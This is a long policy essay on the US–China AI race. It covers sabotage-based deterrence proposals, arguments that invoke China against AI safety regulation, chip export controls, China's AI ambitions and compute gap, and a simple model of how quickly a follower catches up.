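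He would make the offer once an American victory was clear, which is also when China would have the most reason to attack. According to Katzke and Futerman, China might hold off if it thought it could still win. But it would think so only in a close race, and then America would have no lead to use for safety work. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about governments, because players in a game risk nothing, but it does show that people in that position are tempted to fight.

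In the same illustration, suppose China can either accept defeat, worth 0, or sabotage the American project. If sabotage works, both sides end up restrained and China gets 60. If it fails, the result is a war worth −40 to China. Sabotage is then China's better option if it thinks the chance of success is above 40%. An American deal worth 30 to China would raise that threshold to 70%, and so could prevent a war, but only if Beijing trusted the offer. If America offered the deal earlier, before anyone was desperate, China would have less reason to accept because it could still hope to win.

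In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, proposed using this threat as a deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under their proposal, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on its data centres. Knowing this would deter both sides from trying. Amadori and colleagues quote the three comparing sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. Rendall and colleagues quote their fear that officials might otherwise accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

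The proposal offers a way to stop an authoritarian rival without racing or trusting it. It also applies to the United States. If China could sabotage an American bid for dominance, plans like Aschenbrenner's could not get past their second step. Schmidt had spent years urging America to stay ahead of China, and three months earlier he had helped write the Hoover report on democratic advantage. Someone can want America to lead and still oppose a bid for monopoly, but the Chinese government might find it hard to tell the two apart.

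Critics doubted that the threat would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed changes the scheme would need before it could deter anyone. After reviewing these arguments, Rendall and colleagues found it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can see a missile launch. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, and that tests of what it can do are often wrong. A government could therefore mistake a commercial model for a bid for dominance, or miss a real bid until it was too late. Bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere.

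Rendall and colleagues also doubt that governments would go as far as bombing. They draw on Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper about preventive attack, and on Wildeford and Delaney. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. Many policymakers still think of superintelligence as science fiction.

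This reassurance has limits, because disbelief in superintelligence prevents war only until the evidence becomes convincing. That could happen late in a race, when the country that is behind has the least time to think. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Disbelief also makes the threat of sabotage a weaker deterrent, because a rival that doesn't think superintelligence is possible won't attack to prevent it.

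### Three ways to lose

By October 2026 critics had combined these objections. In their paper on the "triple risk" of an AI race, Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could lose in three ways: China could overtake it, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. Strategists know the first two from earlier arms races but sometimes leave out the third. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis without it "drastically incomplete".

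Their worries about war go beyond a deliberate attack on data centres. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state that was losing ground might let machines control the launch of its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Both sides might also enter a conflict believing they would win, because nobody can measure AI power well.

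Rendall and colleagues criticize Aschenbrenner's plan partly on political grounds. The plan works only if the leading country uses its lead to work on safety. They write that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. A different president might care more, so this does not refute the plan in principle, but its supporters have to explain why a government that had just won a race by moving fast would then choose to slow down.

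They also note that the race has more than two possible entrants. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the least cautious decides how much risk everyone takes. Few of those projects could afford to compete at the frontier today, but the problem would return if superintelligence became cheap to build. Supporters of racing can also use this point as a reason for a responsible country to build it first and prevent others from following.

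Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, though an American race could push it into one. This is their main answer to the obvious objection that China might create the same three dangers while America held back.

Whatever the answer, they want the two countries to collaborate on safety research even if they can agree on nothing else, because whoever deployed superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to align it. In the two-state game, safety research that cut the risk from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise each racer's payoff from 25 to 35. But it would also take the risk below 0.4, where each side is tempted to break mutual restraint, so it could make restraint harder to maintain if the two countries had already stopped racing.

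## 2024 and 2025: the race as a reason against regulation

Under the plans of 2024, democracies could give up part of a lead over China to make AI safer. In the same period, companies and politicians cited the rivalry as a reason to oppose measures far smaller than a pause, such as safety plans, reports to the government and state laws on AI.

### California's safety bill

In 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to send safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to switch their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

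Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had set up a campaign website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that this was "the worst time" for new burdens because Chinese companies were rapidly catching up. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that federal rules would be better than state ones and would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China". Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democrats who represented Silicon Valley in Congress, warned that the American lead was "by no means guaranteed".

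Little of these letters was about China. Lofgren and Eshoo mostly argued that nobody yet had reliable ways to test AI for safety, and that the bill would drive open-source developers away. OpenAI mainly argued that national security is a federal matter and that engineers might leave the state. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

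The fear of an exodus also fits poorly with the fear of China. Andreessen Horowitz thought developers could escape the law by leaving California, but an engineer who moves from San Francisco to Texas is a loss only to California. The firm did mention China as a possible destination, which seems far-fetched, since China already required security assessments for public chatbots.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used for something risky. He worried about curtailing innovation but did not mention China. The people who invoked China got the veto they wanted, but Newsom's stated reasons don't show that their argument persuaded him. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires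 the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Biden's order and DeepSeek's R1

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. A week later, American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value on the news, and Trump called R1 "a wake-up call" (Fortune, 2025).

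David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added "Obviously not", according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. But Trump had revoked the order before R1 alarmed anyone, so this was a justification after the fact. It is also hard to see how the order had hamstrung anybody, since its main demand on developers was for reports, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, while it was in force. Three days after the revocation, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) set out to "solidify our position as the global leader in AI".

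Sacks was at best half right about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the rules China adopted in July 2023, which require companies to file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Regulators had dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, but they kept a good deal of regulation, much of it meant to control what AI tells the public.

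Other people had already used those Chinese rules as an argument against American ones. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often invoked national rivalry. It quotes Rijul Gupta, head of DeepMedia AI, who cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Sacks, by contrast, opposed regulation because China supposedly had none.

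R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory could follow a new American method quickly, but not that it could have reached the method first. According to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks thought R1 was about as capable as o1, which was then four months old, and put the American lead at three to six months. DeepSeek had used H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia made for China after the 2022 export controls. Abiri gives a training cost of $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, but adds that DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher.

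People drew very different lessons about policy:

- Sacks took R1 as a reason to free American companies from rules. He did so again in July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).
- A commentary from AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, suggested that access to chips might limit Chinese developers less than people had thought.
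- Amodei thought the export controls mattered more than ever. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that the cost of any given level of AI had been falling for years, that DeepSeek was roughly on that trend, and that far more capable AI would still need millions of chips.
- Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, thought o1 itself had helped DeepSeek. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but by releasing the model it showed rivals that the approach worked.

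The last two are compatible, because a follower may learn a method cheaply and still lack the chips to use it on the largest scale. Sacks's lesson has the least to do with R1, because DeepSeek's success doesn't show whether safety reports had slowed OpenAI.

### OpenAI's list of requests

Early in 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for a national AI plan. OpenAI responded on 13 March, warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by the government, relief from state laws, and freedom to train its models on copyrighted work. Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in the document, with at least one in support of every proposal.

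Authors and publishers had sued OpenAI for training its models on their work without permission. The company replied that this was "fair use", which American copyright law allows. It told the White House that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American developers could not, the race would effectively be over.

The argument has some merit, because a developer with less data may build a worse model. But a company could make the same argument against any law that its Chinese competitors ignore, including privacy law. OpenAI also stood to save money by winning the argument, whatever happened in China. If courts made AI companies pay for books and articles, much of the effect would be to move money from those companies to writers. American AI would slow only to the extent that the companies could not afford the payments or could not get the rights.

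OpenAI had also changed what it wanted America to do about China. In August 2024 it cited the rivalry when it asked for federal regulation in place of California's, and it praised Biden's executive order. By March 2025 the order had been revoked, and OpenAI cited the rivalry again when it asked for a "voluntary partnership" with the federal government and protection from a "patchwork" of state rules.

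Other companies argued the same way. Abiri quotes Google asking Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic, usually the more cautious company, asked the government to eliminate barriers to "rapid AI deployment" and warned that developers might have to move abroad if they could not get enough electricity.

The plan that the White House published in July did not mention copyright, so it left out what OpenAI had asked for on the subject. But at the plan's launch, Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article their models learned from, and that China did not make its companies do so. He left the question to the courts.

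### Ten years without state laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters relied heavily on competition with China as an argument. Arbel and Tokson quote the leader of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China". They also quote advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

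The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opponents from both parties objected that Congress would cancel state protections for groups such as children and musicians without replacing them. Invoking China was not enough to save the moratorium, even though Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

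In an executive order that December, Trump wrote that AI dominance required companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as Fortune (2026) reported. A president cannot repeal state laws, but Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. A month later, David Sacks said that with "1,200 different AI laws in the states", America could lose the race. State legislators had introduced about that many AI bills in 2025, but most never became law.

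### Two ideas of winning

People who agreed that America must win disagreed about what winning meant. Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that democracies would build very powerful AI first. He had told the Senate in July 2023 that AI would pose grave threats to national security within two or three years, and that pausing American development would only hand the power of AI to "adversaries who do not share our values". He has since warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built very powerful AI first.

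David Sacks had a different test of victory, which was whether "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He used "stack" to mean everything from chips to the AI models that run on them. On this view, American companies win by selling as much as possible, and Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. Nvidia called export controls "misguided".

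Much of the disagreement is about AGI. If the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage, selling chips to China may help China win. But several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, who worked with Sacks at the White House, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If he was right, AI is more like electricity or mobile phones, and the important question is whose equipment other countries depend on.

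Each view also suits the companies that hold it. Nvidia earns more when it can sell to more countries, and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that need Nvidia's chips.

The controls had effects that both camps could cite. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that they made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, as Amodei would hope. Chinese developers responded by writing more efficient software and building models that needed less computing power. When Washington began to require licences for the H20, another chip made for China, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that badly explained controls led other countries to replace American suppliers with local ones.

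The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The plan opens with the claim that America is racing other countries for "global dominance" in AI. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards, which is closer to Sacks's idea of victory than to Amodei's. The administration promised to help American companies export complete packages of chips, models and software, but it also promised to enforce existing chip controls more strictly, as Amodei's camp wanted. At home, it would remove regulations, speed up building permits and discourage states from passing strict AI laws.

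Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned of this kind of effect in 2018.

Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, later took the argument further than the plan did. Earlier politicians had mostly cited competition with China to oppose rules they thought unnecessary. In an order to put AI into a range of military systems, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, Hegseth accepted that the danger was real but wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

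### Chips for monarchies and for China

In May 2025 Trump toured the Gulf and announced agreements to supply AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, including for a very large data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi. In November his administration approved the first large sales, allowing a state-backed company in each country to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

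Neither country is a democracy, and ruling families govern both. This is no great problem for someone like Sacks, who argued, according to Wccftech, that if America limited its exports too tightly, other countries would buy cheaper Chinese equipment with fewer conditions. The United States also worked with many autocracies during the Cold War. But this is a defence of American power that doesn't rely on the difference between democracy and autocracy.

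The deals are harder to reconcile with the moral argument for a democratic lead. A Gulf monarchy could use AI for the kind of repression that Amodei fears from China. The US government can reduce this danger by having American companies run the data centres and by controlling who uses them, but these conditions mostly protect American secrets and do less to protect Gulf dissidents. Anthropic had warned in its March submission that authoritarian regimes were "actively courting American AI companies", but in September 2025 it took investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

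On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, but it was much more powerful than the H20. Three days later he signed the order against state AI laws. Within a week, the administration had treated state regulation as a threat to America's lead over China and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the hardware that lead mostly depends on.

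The two decisions are hard to reconcile. Scott Alexander estimates that unrestricted sales of advanced chips to China would reduce America's compute advantage far more than safety laws would. The H200 sales came with conditions, so they should do less damage. Still, anyone whose main worry was China building AGI first would have blocked the sales and accepted the safety laws.

Sacks's view makes the sales more consistent, because they might keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. But it also weakens the case against regulation. If AI is a long commercial contest rather than a sprint to AGI, a few weeks of safety testing will rarely decide it. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that the American government "has not consistently adopted a racing posture". That matters because people who make the race argument usually assume that at least one side is racing.

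### Would deregulation win the race?

Two studies looked at this use of China. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, published the first in August 2025. He did not ask whether the race was real. He accepted for the sake of argument that America wants to beat China and asked whether dropping safety rules would help. He called that policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", and reasoned that it makes sense only if three assumptions all hold:

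1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Getting ahead makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of building AI with little oversight.

Abiri tested these against published evidence and rejected all three. His most detailed evidence is on the first. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell during 2024 from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. The gaps narrowed even though America had far more computing capacity and attracted more than ten times as much private AI investment in 2024. He thinks methods spread through published research, freely available models, theft, and researchers changing jobs.

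These figures probably exaggerate how far China had caught up. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the gap between their scores has to be small, even if one model is much better at harder work. We also can't use a percentage on Chatbot Arena to work out how many months China was behind.

A short lead may also count against Abiri's argument. If America is only two months ahead, a rule that delays it by two months would erase that lead, so rules might matter more than they would with a two-year lead. Abiri replies that a few months' advantage is not worth permanent risks. But Prasad and Welch argue that even briefly losing the lead could be disastrous, so the dispute depends largely on Abiri's third assumption.

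There he considers three periods, borrowed from Amodei's Senate testimony. In the near term he expects unregulated AI to make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier, and after that to help small groups make biological weapons. Later, developers racing towards AGI might deploy systems they cannot control. In each case the country that deregulates faces the danger along with everyone else. This is a good reply to people who count only the benefits of speed, but much of it depends on forecasts about what AI will be able to do.

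On the second assumption, he points to companies that found clear rules helpful and to research on environmental law, where regulation has sometimes encouraged new technology. A car maker that must cut emissions may invent a better engine, but it is less clear what new technology an AI company would develop because it had to file a safety report.

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces who promoted the race story and which policies they wanted. Transformer, whose editor co-wrote the paper, summarised its findings. The data company Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration, telling him that America "Must Win the AI War". Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, had warned Congress that China was outspending America on AI, and the company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz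 and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, which raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Under Biden, Schmidt and researchers at CSET and RAND helped make the case for denying China chips. The investors and former executives with Silicon Valley ties who had influence under Trump argued for selling more American technology abroad. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for work at CSET and RAND.

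The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, likewise calls the arms-race story "a critical asset for US AI firms", partly because other governments may also pay to keep up. OpenAI's "countries plan" had also relied on the hope that governments would pay for this reason.

The history is good evidence that the argument was useful to many of the people making it, but it does not show how many votes the argument changed. The moratorium failed, and Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. The industry also did not have one agenda, since Anthropic and Nvidia both cited competition with China to ask for opposite policies on chips.

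### When rules do cost speed

A person who profits from an argument can still be right. Nvidia's sales have no bearing on whether China would build its own chips faster under an embargo, and Scale AI's contract is not evidence of how much Beijing spends on military AI. Some people who made the argument had much weaker commercial motives. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's Democrats, warned that if America fell behind China on AI it would "fall behind everywhere", but he also wanted safety rules. A critic has to examine the drawbacks of a particular rule to answer such people.

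Some rules clearly do have drawbacks. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had held back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) blamed a long series of such laws for Europe's weak technology industry, although Europe differs from America in many other ways, including how easily young companies can raise money. Perhaps the best evidence comes from China, where regulators softened their 2023 draft because, by Reuters' account, they wanted to support the industry. Chinese officials, at least, seem to have believed that strict licensing would slow their companies down.

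Companies also have a fair complaint about 50 sets of state rules. Two states may define the same risk differently and require different reports, which adds cost without making anyone safer. A single federal law would fix this. The proposed moratorium would have removed the state rules with no guarantee that Congress would later write a federal law to replace them.

A rule that delays each product has a very different effect from one that slows the research itself. Suppose America is six months ahead and both countries otherwise advance at the same speed.

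- If every new model must spend a month in testing before release, the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. Researchers can meanwhile work on the next model.
- If a rule slows research by 5%, America loses 0.6 months of its lead each year, and China catches up after ten years.
- If a rule slows research by 30%, China catches up in about 20 months.

Biden's reporting requirement was probably less of a burden than any of these, and SB 1047 would probably have been closest to the first. A strict licensing system might resemble the third if officials decided each case slowly. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to some kinds of regulation. In 2024 and 2025, the people who made it seldom said how many months of delay a rule would cause, and they used much the same words about a safety report, a copyright claim and a ten-year ban on state laws.

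Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having. They want lawmakers to weigh that lead against the harm a rule would prevent, as lawmakers already do when regulating medicines, cars and power stations.

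## 2025 and 2026: is China's government as determined as the argument says?

David Sacks thought it obvious that China would not hold back its own AI companies, and many people who make the race argument are just as sure that Beijing is determined to win. That could mean any of three claims: that China's leaders are aiming at AGI or superintelligence, that they can get there before the United States, or that they would be unwilling to slow down even if Americans did. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others, because a government could refuse to slow down without caring about superintelligence, or want it badly and lack the chips.

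### What Chinese officials have written

In August 2025 China's State Council published the AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy so far. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The strategy is mostly about putting AI to use. Officials want adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the 2030 goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which is broader than the official target.

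The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026 and sets the government's priorities up to 2030. It mentions AI 52 times by VandeHei's count, about five times as often as the previous plan, and devotes a chapter to computing power. On AGI, the planners promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer points out that the usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a translation can suggest that a Chinese official means AGI in the Silicon Valley sense when he doesn't.

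Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the Party's leaders ask what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals over the next five years. He told Transformer that they had imagined AI in much the same way six years earlier. Those goals probably reflect China's current problems. Its population has shrunk for four years in a row, youth unemployment is about 19%, and domestic demand is weak. AI and robots could ease the shortage of workers, though they might well make youth unemployment worse.

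Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, believes that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and "physical integration", meaning AI in cars, phones and robots. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he attributes this partly to government policy and partly to necessity, because companies that cannot get enough chips have to do more with fewer. If necessity explains much of it, China's aims could change once chips become plentiful, so Chan's account is a better guide to the present than to the future.

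Researchers at CSET offer the strongest contrary reading. They agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society, but they write that it has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They say China is investing in several routes at once, including large language models, brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI, which learns by interacting with the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely way to reach an early form of AGI. If so, a plan full of robots doesn't show that the government has lost interest in AGI, because it may see robots as a way of getting there.

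The absence of a Chinese Manhattan Project may be weak evidence that Beijing isn't determined to build AGI. Transformer calls centralising compute a necessary condition for a serious state effort to build AGI as Silicon Valley defines it, and Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. But Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will get there, and an official who agreed with him would have no reason to gather the country's chips in one place. If the American companies are right about larger models, though, the institute is unlikely to beat them.

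ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the disagreement as an imaginary debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer points out that the Politburo, one of the Party's highest bodies, stressed the development of AGI in spring 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The sceptic's best evidence is that China spent only about $300 million on an earlier AI "megaproject", and spread the money across dozens of small research projects instead of building one giant cluster of computers.

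In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke doubted that China's government was as determined as the argument says. They wrote that most of the country's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate. They also wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that it was unclear whether those leaders wanted it.

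### What the companies and the state have done

Some Chinese company leaders do want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, talks about it, and so do the heads of Zhipu and Alibaba. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Eddie Wu of Alibaba calls AGI the company's primary objective.

Chinese AI companies have much smaller budgets than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings, an average of about $160 billion each. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

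The American government has no Manhattan Project for AGI either. In the United States, the ambition and the money come mostly from companies, so China's lack of a state project would mean little if Chinese companies could spend on the same scale. They can't at present, and the government has not made up the difference.

Beijing treats its AI experts as a strategic asset. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared the travellers might reveal secrets, or Americans might detain them for leverage in negotiations. Such precautions would make sense for a government racing to superintelligence, but also for one merely protecting a valuable industry.

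China's chip policy is harder to reconcile with a short race. After Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Chinese officials limited imports to favour domestic chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within two years, and expected it to decide everything, would presumably have bought every chip it could get. One that expected the contest to last for decades might accept a slower start to avoid depending on Washington. So the import limits are good evidence against a short race but not much evidence either way about a long one.

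There were signs of change by late 2026. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Chinese laboratory leaders were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That may not last, because people who expect AI to improve itself usually expect it to keep improving past human level.

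### How far behind China is

In September 2026 VandeHei put the American lead at about half a year, which he called the consensus of most AI experts Axios talks to. He cautioned that there is no fully reliable way to measure the lead and that every new model changes the estimates. Still, the lead of two or three years that Chinese researchers described in 2023 is clearly gone.

The gap in compute is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI compared Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It estimated that Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. A training run that took a month on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger.

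Chips limit China's AI development more than electricity does. VandeHei cites a forecast that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

We can't infer the ratio of compute between two countries by comparing two sites. Scott Alexander put that ratio at about ten to one in late 2025, which seems inconsistent with a lead of six months. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of AI by two-thirds every year, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute, and no other help, would be about two years behind. Chinese companies are much closer than that, so either the compute ratio is misleading or they are getting other help.

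Part of the explanation is probably that American companies spread their compute over many competing projects and a huge number of customers. Another part is efficiency. Chinese developers rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" models, which run only a fraction of the network on each piece of text, and they save memory by storing a model's numbers with less precision. According to Brookings, DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute.

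Chinese laboratories also rented American chips in other countries. Export controls had stopped companies from shipping the chips to China, but a researcher in Beijing could still use them over the internet. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

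*The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. If Moonshot is right, estimates of the chips inside China understate how many chips Chinese laboratories have been using. But Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound harmful, at least to American officials who might grant licences. It is also too early to see any effect on its models.

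Huawei's chips may fill some of the gap. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already processing a substantial share of users' questions to its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Training a frontier model is harder, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly for weeks without serious faults, so DeepSeek's announcement does not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training. They could still help indirectly by freeing Nvidia chips for other work.

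All this assumes that the important contest is over the best model. VandeHei thinks China is better placed to use AI widely. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and dominates the refining of nearly all the minerals that AI hardware needs. If economic and military power comes mainly from using AI widely, a country six months behind in models could still become the more powerful one. An American lead at the frontier would then matter less than the race argument implies, and the US would lose less by briefly pausing training.

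### How a follower can erase a lead without trying to win

Copying also helps to explain the short lead. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's code and avoids much of the trial and error that went into building that model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns. Chan thinks distillation is probably only a partial explanation. It has technical limits, and Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

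Distillation is only one way for a follower to catch up. Critics of the race metaphor wrote in Lawfare that AI knowledge in general is "leaky", which makes a lead hard to keep. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, calls the result a rubber-band dynamic, in which freely available models close the gap to the frontier within months. He nonetheless describes the contest between the United States and China as "genuinely first-past-the-post". Both claims can be true only if the leader can use a few months' lead to gain an advantage that lasts after the follower has caught up.

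A small extension of Gan's model shows why speed alone does not shake off such a follower. In the original, a is the follower's own monthly progress and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Suppose that the leader does not halt but keeps advancing at a steady speed v. The gap grows until the follower is learning enough to match the leader's speed, and then it stays the same. Measured in months, the lead settles at

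lead = (1 − a/v) / δ

In Gan's example, a/v is 0.19, because diffusion supplies the other 81% of the follower's progress, and δ is 0.135. Changing one thing at a time gives:

| Change | Lead |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months |
| The leader goes 50% faster | 6.5 months |
| The leader goes twice as fast | 6.7 months |
| The follower's own research slows by half | 6.7 months |
| The follower learns half as much from the leader | 12 months |

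In the model, the lead never exceeds 7.4 months however fast the leader goes, because a faster leader also gives the follower more to copy. Preventing copying lengthens the lead much more, which fits Anthropic's hope that a crackdown on copying would help. The numbers are only illustrative, and the model probably understates the effect of chip controls, since a follower with few chips would be slower to copy as well as to invent.

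A follower can narrow the gap without wanting superintelligence. If the leader stopped, a Chinese company that did no frontier research and copied American models only to sell cheap ones would halve the remaining gap about every five months. It would never overtake the leader, because it would have nothing more advanced to copy. To overtake, it would need its own research, enough compute, and a reason to spend heavily on something that nobody else had shown to work.

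So we can't infer much about China's determination to win from how close it is to the frontier. Its closeness does make a long American pause riskier, because even an unambitious follower would erase most of the lead in that time. What happened after that would depend much more on what China's companies and leaders want.

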